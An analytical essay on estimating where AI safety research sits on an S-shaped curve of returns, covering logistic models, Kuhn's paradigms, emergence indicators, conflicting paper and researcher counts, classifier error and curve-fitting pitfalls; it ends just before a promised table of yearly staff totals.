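# How to Tell Where AI Safety Research Sits on an S-Shaped Curve of Returns

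## The S-shaped curve and the evidence each phase would leave

AI safety research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, stay under human control and avoid causing serious harm. It includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check), tests for dangerous abilities, and mathematical work on what goals and agents are. Companies, universities, charities and governments fund this research, and all of them eventually have to ask what another researcher or another million dollars would add.

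The return on additional research effort probably changes as a field grows. In a common view, early effort achieves little because researchers are still working out what the problem is. Results come quickly once they have methods and tools, then progress slows as the tractable questions run out. A graph of total progress against total effort would look like a stretched letter S.

A funder should behave differently on different parts of the curve. When returns are diminishing, each extra dollar buys less than the one before. For that case, *concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources), recommends spreading the money by funding whatever looks best at the margin, switching when something else looks better, and not worrying much about what other donors are doing. When returns are increasing, that advice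 fails. Ten donors looking at ten equally promising projects should all back the same one, and a donor who gives a little to each may achieve close to nothing. Mistakes also do more harm, because a project on the edge of being worth funding should get either no money or quite a lot.

### The logistic returns curve

A returns curve relates total research effort to total progress on the problem. Time is not one of its axes. The standard formula for an S-shaped one is the logistic curve:

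R(E) = K / (1 + exp(−s(E − E0)))

Here E is the total effort so far, R(E) is the total progress that this effort has produced, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling, the most progress the field could ever make on the problem. The steepness s fixes how abruptly the curve rises, and the midpoint E0 is the amount of effort at which the field has reached half of K. ("Effort" lumps together researcher time, money, computing power and the labour of AI systems, which is already a simplification. Donny Feng, in an essay on how funders choose between causes, points out that a technical area such as AI safety may have enough money and too few qualified people.)

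What a funder wants to know is the marginal return, the extra progress that one more unit of effort brings. That is the slope of the curve, and differentiating the formula gives

dR/dE = sR(1 − R/K)

The factor R stands for results that researchers can already build on, so progress leads to further progress. The factor 1 − R/K is the share of the problem still unsolved. Progress is slow near the start, when R is tiny, and near the end, when 1 − R/K is tiny. It is fastest at the midpoint, where the rate is sK/4.

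With K = 100, s = 0.1 and E0 = 50, the first ten units of effort add 1.1 points of progress, the third ten add 7.2, and the fifth ten add 23.1. The same gains then recur in reverse order, with the sixth ten adding 23.1, the eighth ten 7.2, and the tenth ten 1.1.

A field on this curve passes through three phases. Each added unit of effort yields little in the pre-threshold phase, more and more in the accelerating phase, and less and less in the saturating phase. Feng calls roughly the same stages lag, growth and maturity. The accelerating phase ends exactly at the midpoint, E0. Its start has to be set by convention, for example at a tenth of the ceiling, because the marginal return rises smoothly all the way to the midpoint.

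Because the curve is symmetric, a return of 7.2 points per ten units occurs once on the way up and once on the way down, so it takes at least two measurements to tell whether a field's returns are rising or falling. Averages can also mislead. In the example, total progress divided by total effort keeps rising until about 67 units, well after the marginal return has started to fall. Average costs can drop even when returns never increase, as *concave and convex altruism* notes with the case of a photographer. Once the equipment is set up, every extra picture costs about the same, but the average cost per picture keeps falling.

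Research fields may not follow an S-shaped curve at all. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours says that whole problem areas usually have diminishing returns, most likely logarithmic, because people take the best opportunities first. Returns might increase at very small scales, but 80,000 Hours isn't sure even of that, since the first people to look at a new problem also learn whether it is worth working on. If this is right, there is no pre-threshold or accelerating phase to look for, and the only open question is how far returns have already fallen.

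The case for an S-shaped curve rests mainly on set-up costs. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) points out that people who start on a new problem have no earlier knowledge to draw on and no mentors, and must win support from an audience that has never heard of the issue. *Stop assuming 'declining returns' in small charities* (80,000 Hours) argues similarly that specialisation and fixed costs outweigh diminishing returns while a charity is small, which makes its total output S-shaped. That argument may not apply to a whole field, since 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely inside organisations than across problem areas.

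A comment under *concave and convex altruism* raises a subtler objection. Nobody knows in advance how much effort it takes to get past a threshold. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, each early unit of effort has some chance of crossing it, so expected returns diminish even though the true curve is an S. That seems correct, but it concerns what to expect before examining the evidence. The field still sits somewhere on a particular curve, and evidence could show where.

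So far people have mostly relied on judgement to place AI safety on the curve. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a podcast remark that saulius quotes, said of returns that "it's actually an S curve". He took AI as his example, saying that if nobody had ever thought about the subject, newcomers wouldn't know what to do. MacAskill believed in 2020 that people had already done the groundwork for AI. A year later Arepo, a commenter under saulius's post, put AI research "at the far left end of the graph", arguing that nobody was then building anything like dangerous AI, so papers only informed more papers. The two were considering much the same field but disagreed about where it sat on the curve. It would help to have an indicator, meaning a measurable quantity whose expected value differs between the phases.

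### Growth curves are not returns curves

Nearly all the existing data are growth curves, which plot a quantity, such as the number of papers or researchers, against time. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, counts AI safety papers at the research venues it covers. It finds 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. On average, the count slightly more than doubled every year. Figures like these can't show that the field is on the steep part of the S, because they leave out effort. The number of people writing the papers might also have doubled every year, or even tripled.

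Suppose, for example, that total progress R and total effort E follow the curve R = √E, which is not S-shaped. Returns diminish from the first unit of effort, because the marginal return, 1/(2√E), always falls as effort grows. If total effort grows by 21% a year, total progress grows by 10% a year for as long as that continues, because the square root of 1.21 is 1.1.

| Year | Total effort E | Total progress R | Marginal return |
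|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 121 | 11.0 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 259 | 16.1 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 673 | 25.9 | 0.019 |

Over ten years, progress follows an exact exponential curve while the marginal return drops by 61%. Measuring yearly output instead of total output doesn't reveal this drop, because the yearly additions (1.00, 1.10, 1.21 and so on) also grow by 10% a year. Exponential growth is therefore compatible with increasing returns but can't prove them, however long it lasts.

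The reverse inference fails as well. Imagine a field with constant returns, R = E, whose funders gradually run out of money. Effort levels off, so progress levels off, and the growth curve bends over just as it would under saturation. (Someone could fit a logistic to those data and get a ceiling out, but it would be a ceiling on that quantity over time, and not K.)

The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of progress. In the discussion under *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, one participant cites evidence that research inputs bring diminishing returns across many fields. A reply uses the example of computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but because chips now hold so many transistors, each researcher adds roughly 58,000 times as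 many per year. Returns therefore fell if progress is measured in doublings, but rose if it is measured in transistors. AI safety has no agreed unit, so any claim about the shape of its curve depends on a choice of what to count.

Even perfect data on effort would leave a gap at the bottom of the curve. A pre-threshold field produces almost nothing, and so does a dead end. Behavioral Scientist's *What Shape Does Progress Take?* compares the situation to a bridge, which is useless until the last segment is in place, and concedes that sometimes nobody can tell an S-curve from a flat line. Its real case is Moving to Opportunity, an experiment in five large US cities in the 1990s that gave a random selection of families vouchers for housing in low-poverty neighbourhoods. The families were safer and healthier, but the gains in earnings and employment that people had hoped for didn't seem to appear.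 In 2016 the economist Raj Chetty and co-authors published a study of the children who had been under 13 when their families got the vouchers. As adults they earned more than comparable children whose families had received ordinary vouchers or none, and they were more likely to have gone to college. Anyone who had judged by the first results would have given up too soon. (Though that is a story about a success. Dead ends rarely get a follow-up study two decades later, so it says little about how often patience pays.)

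Early output is a poor guide, so it makes sense to look at how researchers organise their work, which can change before their results do.

### Paradigms

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how a young field differs from a mature one. A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, starts with an achievement that draws a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. The paradigm gives them shared concepts, methods and model solutions, which students learn before doing their own research.

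Before a field has its first paradigm, competing schools each rebuild it from the foundations. Kuhn's main example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some took attraction to be the basic phenomenon. Others thought electricity was a fluid, tried to bottle it, and produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win the others over to his theory. Electricians could then stop arguing about fundamentals and take on narrower, more precise and more demanding experiments. According to Kuhn, the "effectiveness and efficiency of electrical research increased accordingly".

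Paradigms affect returns, since the same effort produced more after Franklin than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that in the early period much intellectual energy goes into disputes with other schools, which leaves little for a research tradition and makes collective progress hard. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it here is a historian's judgement about one science, with no figures for effort or output.

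People in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want, often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a web page about agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are), defines the term as lacking generally agreed concepts, theories and methods. It adds that researchers do agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. People dispute how well the label fits, but it describes agreement among researchers rather than what their effort yields, so a pre-paradigmatic field is not necessarily pre-threshold. Kuhn credits the rival early schools of optics with significant contributions, on which Newton later drew. A field can therefore make progress without a paradigm, and a field that has one may already be saturating.

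### Five attributes of emergence

Researchers who study innovation have tried to turn this kind of story into things one can measure. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, went through twelve studies that define emerging technologies and drew out five attributes:

- Radical novelty. The technology works on a different basic principle from whatever did the job before, or puts an existing technology to a new use.
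- Relatively fast growth, in people, funding or publications, compared with other technologies in the same domain.
- Coherence. A community of experts forms around the technology, which acquires an identity separate from its parent fields and keeps it.
- Prominent impact. The technology changes who works in a domain and how they produce knowledge, whether the domain is one disease or the whole economy.
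- Uncertainty and ambiguity. Nobody can yet put odds on the outcomes, or even list them all, and different groups attach different meanings to the technology.

Rotolo and colleagues sketch three periods, which they call pre-emergence, emergence and post-emergence. Over these periods, growth, coherence and impact rise along an S-shaped curve, while novelty and uncertainty fall along a reversed one. The sketch follows a technology through time and has no measure of effort, so everything above about growth curves applies to it, even though its periods look much like the three phases of a returns curve. The sketch is also stylised, and Rotolo and colleagues did not fit it to data.

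Of the five, only coherence leaves countable traces early. Rival terms give way to a few standard ones, and acronyms appear. Conferences add a session on the topic, then a track, and later someone founds a dedicated conference or journal. Kuhn gives some reason for caution about journals. Journals and specialist societies used to accompany a field's first paradigm, but both have since acquired a prestige of their own, so a group can found them without having a paradigm. Rotolo and colleagues see a related problem in nanotechnology, whose promoters had a reason to present a mix of materials research as one coherent field, because governments would fund it.

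People measure growth more than any other attribute, but it is close to useless at the start because the papers don't exist yet. Rotolo and colleagues suggest that funding records might give earlier hints. Impact is no more useful early on, because there are only expectations to go by, and promoters inflate them (press releases once promised that the Segway scooter would "change walking"). An analyst can form a view of novelty and uncertainty by reading reviews, editorials and news, but judging novelty this way takes technical knowledge. In hindsight, document counts and citation maps work well for growth and novelty and could work for impact, but methods for measuring uncertainty remain largely undeveloped.

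Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model*, also find no consensus on the list of attributes, and add two of their own, collaboration and technological impact. Rotolo and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness in the underlying research, which is that studies tend to examine technologies that did emerge, without a comparison group of ones that could have and didn't. The studies also offer little on how emergence ends. They therefore provide some basis for describing a rising field, much less for estimating how often a field shows the same signs and then fades, and very little for recognising the top of the curve.

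### What each phase predicts

The predictions below therefore come mostly from reasoning, some based on the formula and some on Kuhn's account of schools and training. The co-authorship row is based on work by Bettencourt and colleagues, as summarised by Rotolo and colleagues. They report that as a new field forms, researchers have more co-authors on average, the chains linking any two of them stay the same length or shorten, and a growing share of all links falls within the largest connected group. That group is called a giant component once it includes most of the field's authors.

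"Cumulative building" means that later work uses earlier results as premises, methods or tools, rather than just mentioning them. "Independence" is the point at which a newcomer can choose a research direction and supervise others. "Results per unit of effort" refers to the most recent units of effort, not the average since the field began. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that two phases in the same row share, so observing it can't distinguish between them. A dead end would match the pre-threshold column in every row.

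| Indicator | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | Few, with slow growth † | Many, with fast growth † | Many, with slow growth †, or fast growth † if effort is rising fast enough |
| Citations | Mostly to other fields and a few founding texts; little cumulative building | Frequent cumulative building †, much of it on recent results | Frequent cumulative building †, mostly on an older core |
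| Co-authorship | Small, separate groups | A giant component † takes shape; co-authors per researcher increase | A giant component † persists; co-authors per researcher level off |
| Newcomers | Few arrive; independence comes slowly † for lack of mentors and textbooks | Many arrive; independence comes quickly, through standard methods | Arrivals level off or fall; independence comes slowly † because there is more to learn first |
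| Agreement on open problems | Low; schools dispute the fundamentals | Rising, and eventually high † | High †; the problems left are very hard or minor |
| Results per unit of effort | Low † and barely rising | Rising clearly | Falling, and eventually low † |

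## Deciding what counts as AI safety research and counting the papers

The number of papers per year looks like the simplest indicator, but counting them requires deciding which papers belong to the field. Counts of AI safety papers up to 2023 range from 215 to about 45,000. Those two counts are based on different sources and different definitions of "safety", so both could be right.

### Steps in a publication count

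A count that other people can repeat takes five steps:

1. Choose the venues and years. A fixed list of conferences gives a known total to divide by, though it leaves out everything published elsewhere.
2. Write a definition, with rules for borderline papers, before looking at any results.
3. Classify every paper in every year by the same rules.
4. Check the classifier against human judgement, using papers it rejected as well as papers it accepted.
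5. Report the share of all papers along with the number.

The share matters because machine learning has grown fast. Three of its leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. A topic whose share stayed constant would have had 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019.

### The definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, uses one of the widest definitions. *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that focuses on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness to noisy data, explanations of a model's decisions, and bias in training data. ETO staff labelled articles by this definition, revising it over several rounds, and then built a classifier to reproduce their labels. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports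 about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research.

*Whose Safety?* draws a much tighter boundary. There, safety means understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. General reliability goes into a separate class. The definition needs a ruling for each kind of borderline paper:

- Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even toy ones. An explanation meant for someone affected by a decision counts as ethics.
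- Extracting private data from a language model is safety, but training methods that preserve privacy are ethics.
- Work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail) is safety for language models and agents, and reliability for narrow vision models.

The rule on adversarial robustness is sensible in any single year, but over several years it may add some growth to the safety count. As researchers who already studied adversarial attacks switch from image classifiers to language models, their papers can start to count as safety research just because the target changed.

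ETO's definition is wide, but it ordinarily excludes research agendas and is less likely to include articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. Such work could be a large part of what researchers do in a pre-threshold field. If so, a count using ETO's definition would understate research in the early years, and some of the later growth in the count would come from a change in the kind of work researchers do.

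### Four ways of finding the papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to find safety and ethics papers among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They first kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The language model then kept the 6,442 whose main contribution it judged to be to safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, and Roytburg and Miller call them "pure" safety papers.

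Searching by keyword takes little effort, but it misses some safety papers and lets in papers on other topics. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. The false-positive rate across the whole collection must have been much lower, since the two keyword lists together matched only 12% of the collection. The 91% is probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The language model also can't recover safety papers that the keywords missed.

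*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, which classifies papers with a language model instead of keywords. The model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019 and sorted the papers into safety, reliability and explanation, ethics, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under safety.

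*Whose Safety?* applies the same method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and adds a second reading. The first reading tends to keep doubtful papers. In the second, a model rates whether safety is a side note in the paper, one of its main goals or the primary goal, and papers where it is a side note are removed. The first reading kept 3,172 safety papers, and the second kept 2,182 of those. This method costs more than a keyword search, but a model can use context to distinguish alignment with human values from the alignment of two images.

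One way to find safety papers is to start with known ones and look for others that cite them. Corm, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, built a 2026 database of nearly 4,000 papers this way. Corm started with about 350 papers, some from existing lists and some that the AI model Claude had found. About 8,000 other papers cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety.

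This method can find papers at any venue, including preprints, which authors post online before peer review or instead of it. It measures growth poorly, though. A paper can only cite work that already exists, so the search tends to miss early papers, and the database's coverage is weakest for 2020 and 2021. The method also favours research close to the starting papers and provides no total from which to calculate safety research's share. It can't fairly test whether safety papers build on one another, because the search found most of them through their citations of other safety papers.

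In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish 707 hand-selected alignment preprints from 1,679 other preprints that those papers cited. They converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. Given one paper from each group, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four (an AUC of 0.75, where guessing would get 0.5).

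They ran the classifier on the AI section of arXiv, the field's main preprint server, and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%, more than six times the number in the hand-picked set. The classifier had been tested on hard cases, because papers that alignment researchers cite often resemble alignment papers, and it easily rejected quantum physics papers. Still, given its error rate, the enlarged set probably contains a lot of ordinary AI research.

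In Kirchner and colleagues' hand-picked set, the number of alignment preprints fell sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they built the classifier to find more. Once they added the papers it found, preprints rose about as fast as posts. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ("TAI" is transformative AI), a hand-built list they had started from, had also shown a 2020 drop in technical safety research. Anyone who trusted the first count could have mistaken a backlog of uncollected papers for saturation in the field.

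### The yearly counts

In the table below, the three-conference columns come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* and the ten-conference columns from *Whose Safety?*. The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because the tracker's count came out before that year's NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety share, three conferences | Safety share, ten conferences | Safety papers, three conferences | Safety papers, ten conferences | All accepted papers, three conferences | All accepted papers, ten conferences |
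|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – | 9 | – | 2,701 | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 26 | 34 | 3,669 | 6,946 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 0.7% with 2022 | 31 | 126 with 2022 | 4,674 | 8,302 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | see 2021 | 48 | see 2021 | 4,998 | 8,633 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 101 | 160 | 6,619 | 10,736 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 370 | 580 | 8,905 | 14,513 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 744 | 1,282 | 12,249 | 20,160 |
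| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – | 999 | – | 11,979 | – |

*Whose Safety?* counts 2,182 safety papers over six years. It gives counts for 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which add up to 2,056, so 2021 and 2022 must account for the other 126.

The two series count different numbers of papers mainly because one covers many more conferences. In the years that both report separately, their safety shares differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, and both shares jump between 2023 and 2024. Over 2020–2025, safety makes up 3.2% of papers in the tracker and 3.1% in *Whose Safety?*. The tracker's 999 papers for 2026 aren't directly comparable with its 744 for 2025, because a conference is missing. The 8.3% share is a fairer comparison, since safety has a similar share at all three conferences.

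This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both projects sort papers into nearly identical classes and use models from the same family, DeepSeek. They have shown that the count is repeatable under one definition, but not that the definition is right. They may also be counting different papers, since interpretability dominated in *Whose Safety?*, while adversarial robustness was the largest research area in the tracker's early years.

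Similar totals can be misleading because they may count different papers. Roytburg and Miller's pure safety papers make up 2.8% of their collection, which is close to the other two figures. But when *Whose Safety?* reclassified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had put under safety, its model classified only 27% as safety. It put 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning, and most of the rest under ethics. Roytburg and Miller follow an older, broader agenda that includes robustness and system verification in safety.

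Where the boundary is drawn affects the trend as well as the level. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) used keywords for topics as varied as hate speech, factual errors and weapons. At the same three conferences and the main language-processing ones, they found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of the total) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%). That share rose by a third, while the tracker's share rose sixfold. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29% in a year when the tracker's count more than tripled.

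So the same period can look like steady expansion or a sudden take-off. A funder who cares about loss of control should probably use the narrow boundary, because the wide one mixes in mature research that may be at a different point on its own returns curve. A second count with a wider boundary would still be worth publishing. *Whose Safety?* makes this fairly easy, because readers can add its reliability class back in.

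### Classifier errors

A small error rate can do a lot of damage when the thing being counted is rare. Let p be the true share of safety papers, t the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of other papers that it wrongly calls safety. The measured share is then

m = tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose that the classifier catches 90% of safety papers and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. If the true share is 1%, it reports 1.89%, and more than half of the papers it accepts are mistakes. If the true share is 8%, it reports 8.12%. The field has grown eightfold relative to everything else, but the count shows growth of only 4.3 times. With good estimates of t and f, an analyst can undo this by solving for the true share:

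p = (m − f) / (t − f)

Similarly, in *Whose Safety?*, the safety share after the first, generous reading was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. The paper treats this steady gap as evidence that the generous reading didn't create the trend. That seems right about the direction, but the size of the increase is much less certain. The final share rose thirteenfold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Adding the gap back gives a rise from roughly 2% to 8%, which is only fourfold, so the second reading accounts for much of the headline growth.

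The second reading is also where the classifier is least reliable. To check both stages, *Whose Safety?* gave a sample of papers to a language model from another family and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On whether to keep a paper at the first stage, as either safety or ethics, the models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether the paper's concern with safety or ethics was more than a side note, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. (Most papers pass the second stage, so chance alone produces a lot of agreement. A measure that copes better with lopsided data gives 0.79.)

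One of the paper's two authors then labelled the disputed papers, siding with the original model in 29 of 34 disputes at the second stage but only 12 of 30 at the first. All 18 first-stage mistakes were papers that the model should have dropped, and the second reading is meant to remove such papers. Nobody checked the papers on which the two models agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have been missed.

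Roytburg and Miller had 120 of their language model's decisions checked by two people, who agreed with the model 91% and 94% of the time. Those 120 papers had all passed the keyword stage, so the check couldn't find papers that the keywords had missed. The tracker publishes its model's reasoning for every paper, so outsiders can look for mistakes, but the post gives no measured error rate.

A better check would have people label random samples from both early and late years, without seeing the model's answers. In the example above, with a true share of 1%, only about one rejected paper in a thousand is a missed safety paper, so finding enough of them would take a huge sample. It would be more practical to sample heavily from neighbouring classes such as reliability, where most of the missed papers probably are.

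### What conference counts miss

A lot of AI safety research never appears at a conference. The collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022 included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 hand-picked preprints. Posts range from passing thoughts to full research papers, so the three-to-one ratio overstates the forum's share of the work. Still, leaving the forum out would remove much of the field's early theory. Corm originally had few forum posts in the LessWrong database but has since finished a first attempt at adding them.

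Conventional literature reviews also miss much of the research that appears outside peer-reviewed venues. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023. They found 2,666 papers there and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then read through the results and kept 383. They warn that their review leaves out most preprints, along with the discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

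Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints because these are unreviewed, may appear again at a conference, and are too numerous to search. Matching titles would remove most of the duplicates. Searching has also become much easier. *The Guardrail*, a free website, collects new arXiv preprints every day and uses a language model to pick out and tag the safety research. Lack of review is a drawback for measuring progress, but less of one for measuring activity.

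Even within a conference, a count may cover only part of the programme. *Whose Safety?* excludes workshop papers, which are often shorter or more preliminary, and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests for dangerous abilities could easily end up. The tracker found just nine papers on control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm. That is weak evidence that few people work on control, because so much safety research comes out as reports, preprints and blog posts.

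Unpublished work inside AI companies is the hardest to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated the companies' safety share from the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A commenter pointed out that the count missed posts that appeared only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. The missing posts are easy to add, but another commenter noted that the companies don't publish most of their research on making language models more capable, so safety's share of their published work could be far from its share of all their work.

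A count that misses some work still shows the trend fairly well if the missing share stays constant. That share can change when researchers change where or whether they publish. If forum writers start submitting to conferences, the conference count rises without any extra research. If companies start keeping more of their safety work private, the count flattens and the field appears to be saturating. Counting conference papers, preprints and forum posts separately each year, with duplicates removed, would reveal the first shift. Detecting the second would require figures from the companies.

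## Testing whether growth has begun to slow

The number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences has risen every year since 2019. If the field were saturating, that growth should eventually slow, unless effort was rising fast enough to hide it. The usual way to look for a slowdown is to fit two curves to the same series, an exponential, which never slows, and a logistic, which does. (This logistic is a growth curve, so its ceiling is a number of papers or researchers, not K.)

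### Fitting the two curves

The exponential is N(t) = N0 exp(rt), and the logistic is

N(t) = C / (1 + (C/N0 − 1) exp(−rt))

N0 is the starting value, r the continuous growth rate and C the ceiling. As C grows, the logistic turns into the exponential, so with its extra parameter it always fits at least as well. A slightly better fit is therefore no evidence of a ceiling. A fair comparison goes like this:

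1. Fit both curves to complete years only, with an honest error for each point.
2. Penalise the logistic for its third parameter. One common rule, the Akaike information criterion, prefers the logistic only if it raises the log-likelihood (a measure of how well a curve explains the data) by more than 1. Short series call for a bigger penalty.
3. Fix the ceiling at a range of values, refit everything else each time, and note how much worse the fit gets. If a ceiling of 100,000 fits about as well as one of 1,000, the data can't tell them apart.
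4. Refit without the last two or three years and see which curve predicts them better.

Young fields usually fail at the third step. Take a series that starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year:

| Year | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 3.32 | 4.33 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 5.75 | 10.96 | 12.18 |
| 15 | 8.25 | 30.05 | 42.52 |
| 20 | 9.43 | 59.99 | 148.41 |

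The three futures differ greatly after twenty years but are nearly the same after three. If the curves started at 34 papers, the number that *Whose Safety?* counted for 2020, they would reach 65, 71 and 72 in the third year. Chance alone moves a count of 72 by about 8 or 9 in either direction, even without classifier errors.

In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows the growth rate in advance either. An exponential growing at 0.215 a year stays within 1% of the curve with a ceiling of 10 for all three years. An analyst with those data couldn't distinguish a field that will soon reach its ceiling from one that is growing a little more slowly and has no limit.

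Biologists run into the same problem with tumours. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows that a logistic curve far below its ceiling is just an exponential, so early data can't fix the ceiling. Twenty-two simulated measurements from the first five days of growth were enough to recover only the growth rate. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve gave an extremely wide range for the ceiling, but pinned down the growth rate and starting size better than an equal number of points spread over the whole curve. So early data can show how fast a field is growing but are a poor guide to where it will stop.

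Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, is more optimistic about data that reach further along the curve. From 40,000 simulated fits, Modis and Alain Debecker estimated that if the data cover about half the curve, with errors of around 10% on each point, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, at 95% confidence. But knowing that the data cover half the curve requires already knowing roughly where the ceiling is.

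Modis also warns that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, and that noisier data make the bias worse. To compensate, Modis usually runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later, though Modis notes that this was within the expected error. The counts for AI safety are noisy and the series short, so this bias would tend to make the field look saturated when it isn't.

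Choosing yearly or cumulative figures can also change the forecast dramatically, as it does for Microsoft's revenue. Modis would fit cumulative figures for something that fills its niche and ends, like sales of a single product, and yearly figures for something that is here to stay. Yearly figures are better for spotting a slowdown in a research field, because a cumulative total keeps rising even when the yearly number is falling.

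A logistic may also be the wrong shape. *Publication growth in science*, a chapter on models of how the literature grows, mentions several alternatives and says that none is generally accepted. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that if early data contain no information about the ceiling, choosing a formula that yields one only produces "spurious certainty". It gives the example of a new technology whose first users are enthusiasts. If the majority behave differently, data on the enthusiasts do not show when adoption will peak or how far it will go.

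AI safety could easily be such a case. In the three-conference count, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth has come from a different group of people, and data from the early years are little help in predicting how many more of them will join.

### Counting researchers

Growth can be measured in people as well as papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety, with the year each was founded and an estimate of its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Its technical list originally had 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. An exponential curve fitted the data for 2010 to 2025 best, with annual growth of 21% in FTEs and 24% in organisations.

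A model McAleese built in 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% below the 620 in the new list. Checking an old forecast against later data is a good test of whether growth is slowing, and on its face this result suggests that it is not.

The original list mistakenly includes Apart Research, a group that runs research events and fellowships, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. In a revised version it appears once, with 30, and the totals fall to 629 listed and 604 active. The fitted growth rate is still 21%.

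A more serious objection came from a commenter at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley. The commenter argued that the figure covers only people at AI safety organisations and misses many who work on safety elsewhere, especially in universities, without using the label. The list gave CHAI 10 FTEs, but the commenter would have said 18 technical FTEs. It also left out many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. Some staff at the listed organisations don't work on safety, which inflates the count, but the commenter expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese agreed that the list is only a proxy for the size of the field.

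If most new papers come from researchers outside the known organisations, a count based on a list of those organisations will miss much of the field's growth as well as part of its total output.

There is also a problem with how the past figures were made. The list has one staff number per organisation, with nothing for earlier years. The yearly totals therefore appear to come from placing each organisation's present staff in the year it was founded. Anthropic enters in 2021 with 40 people, and Google DeepMind enters in 2010 with 30, whatever their safety teams looked like at the time. Adding up the revised list this way gives the following totals, with 25 FTEs removed in 2024 for three organisations that closed:

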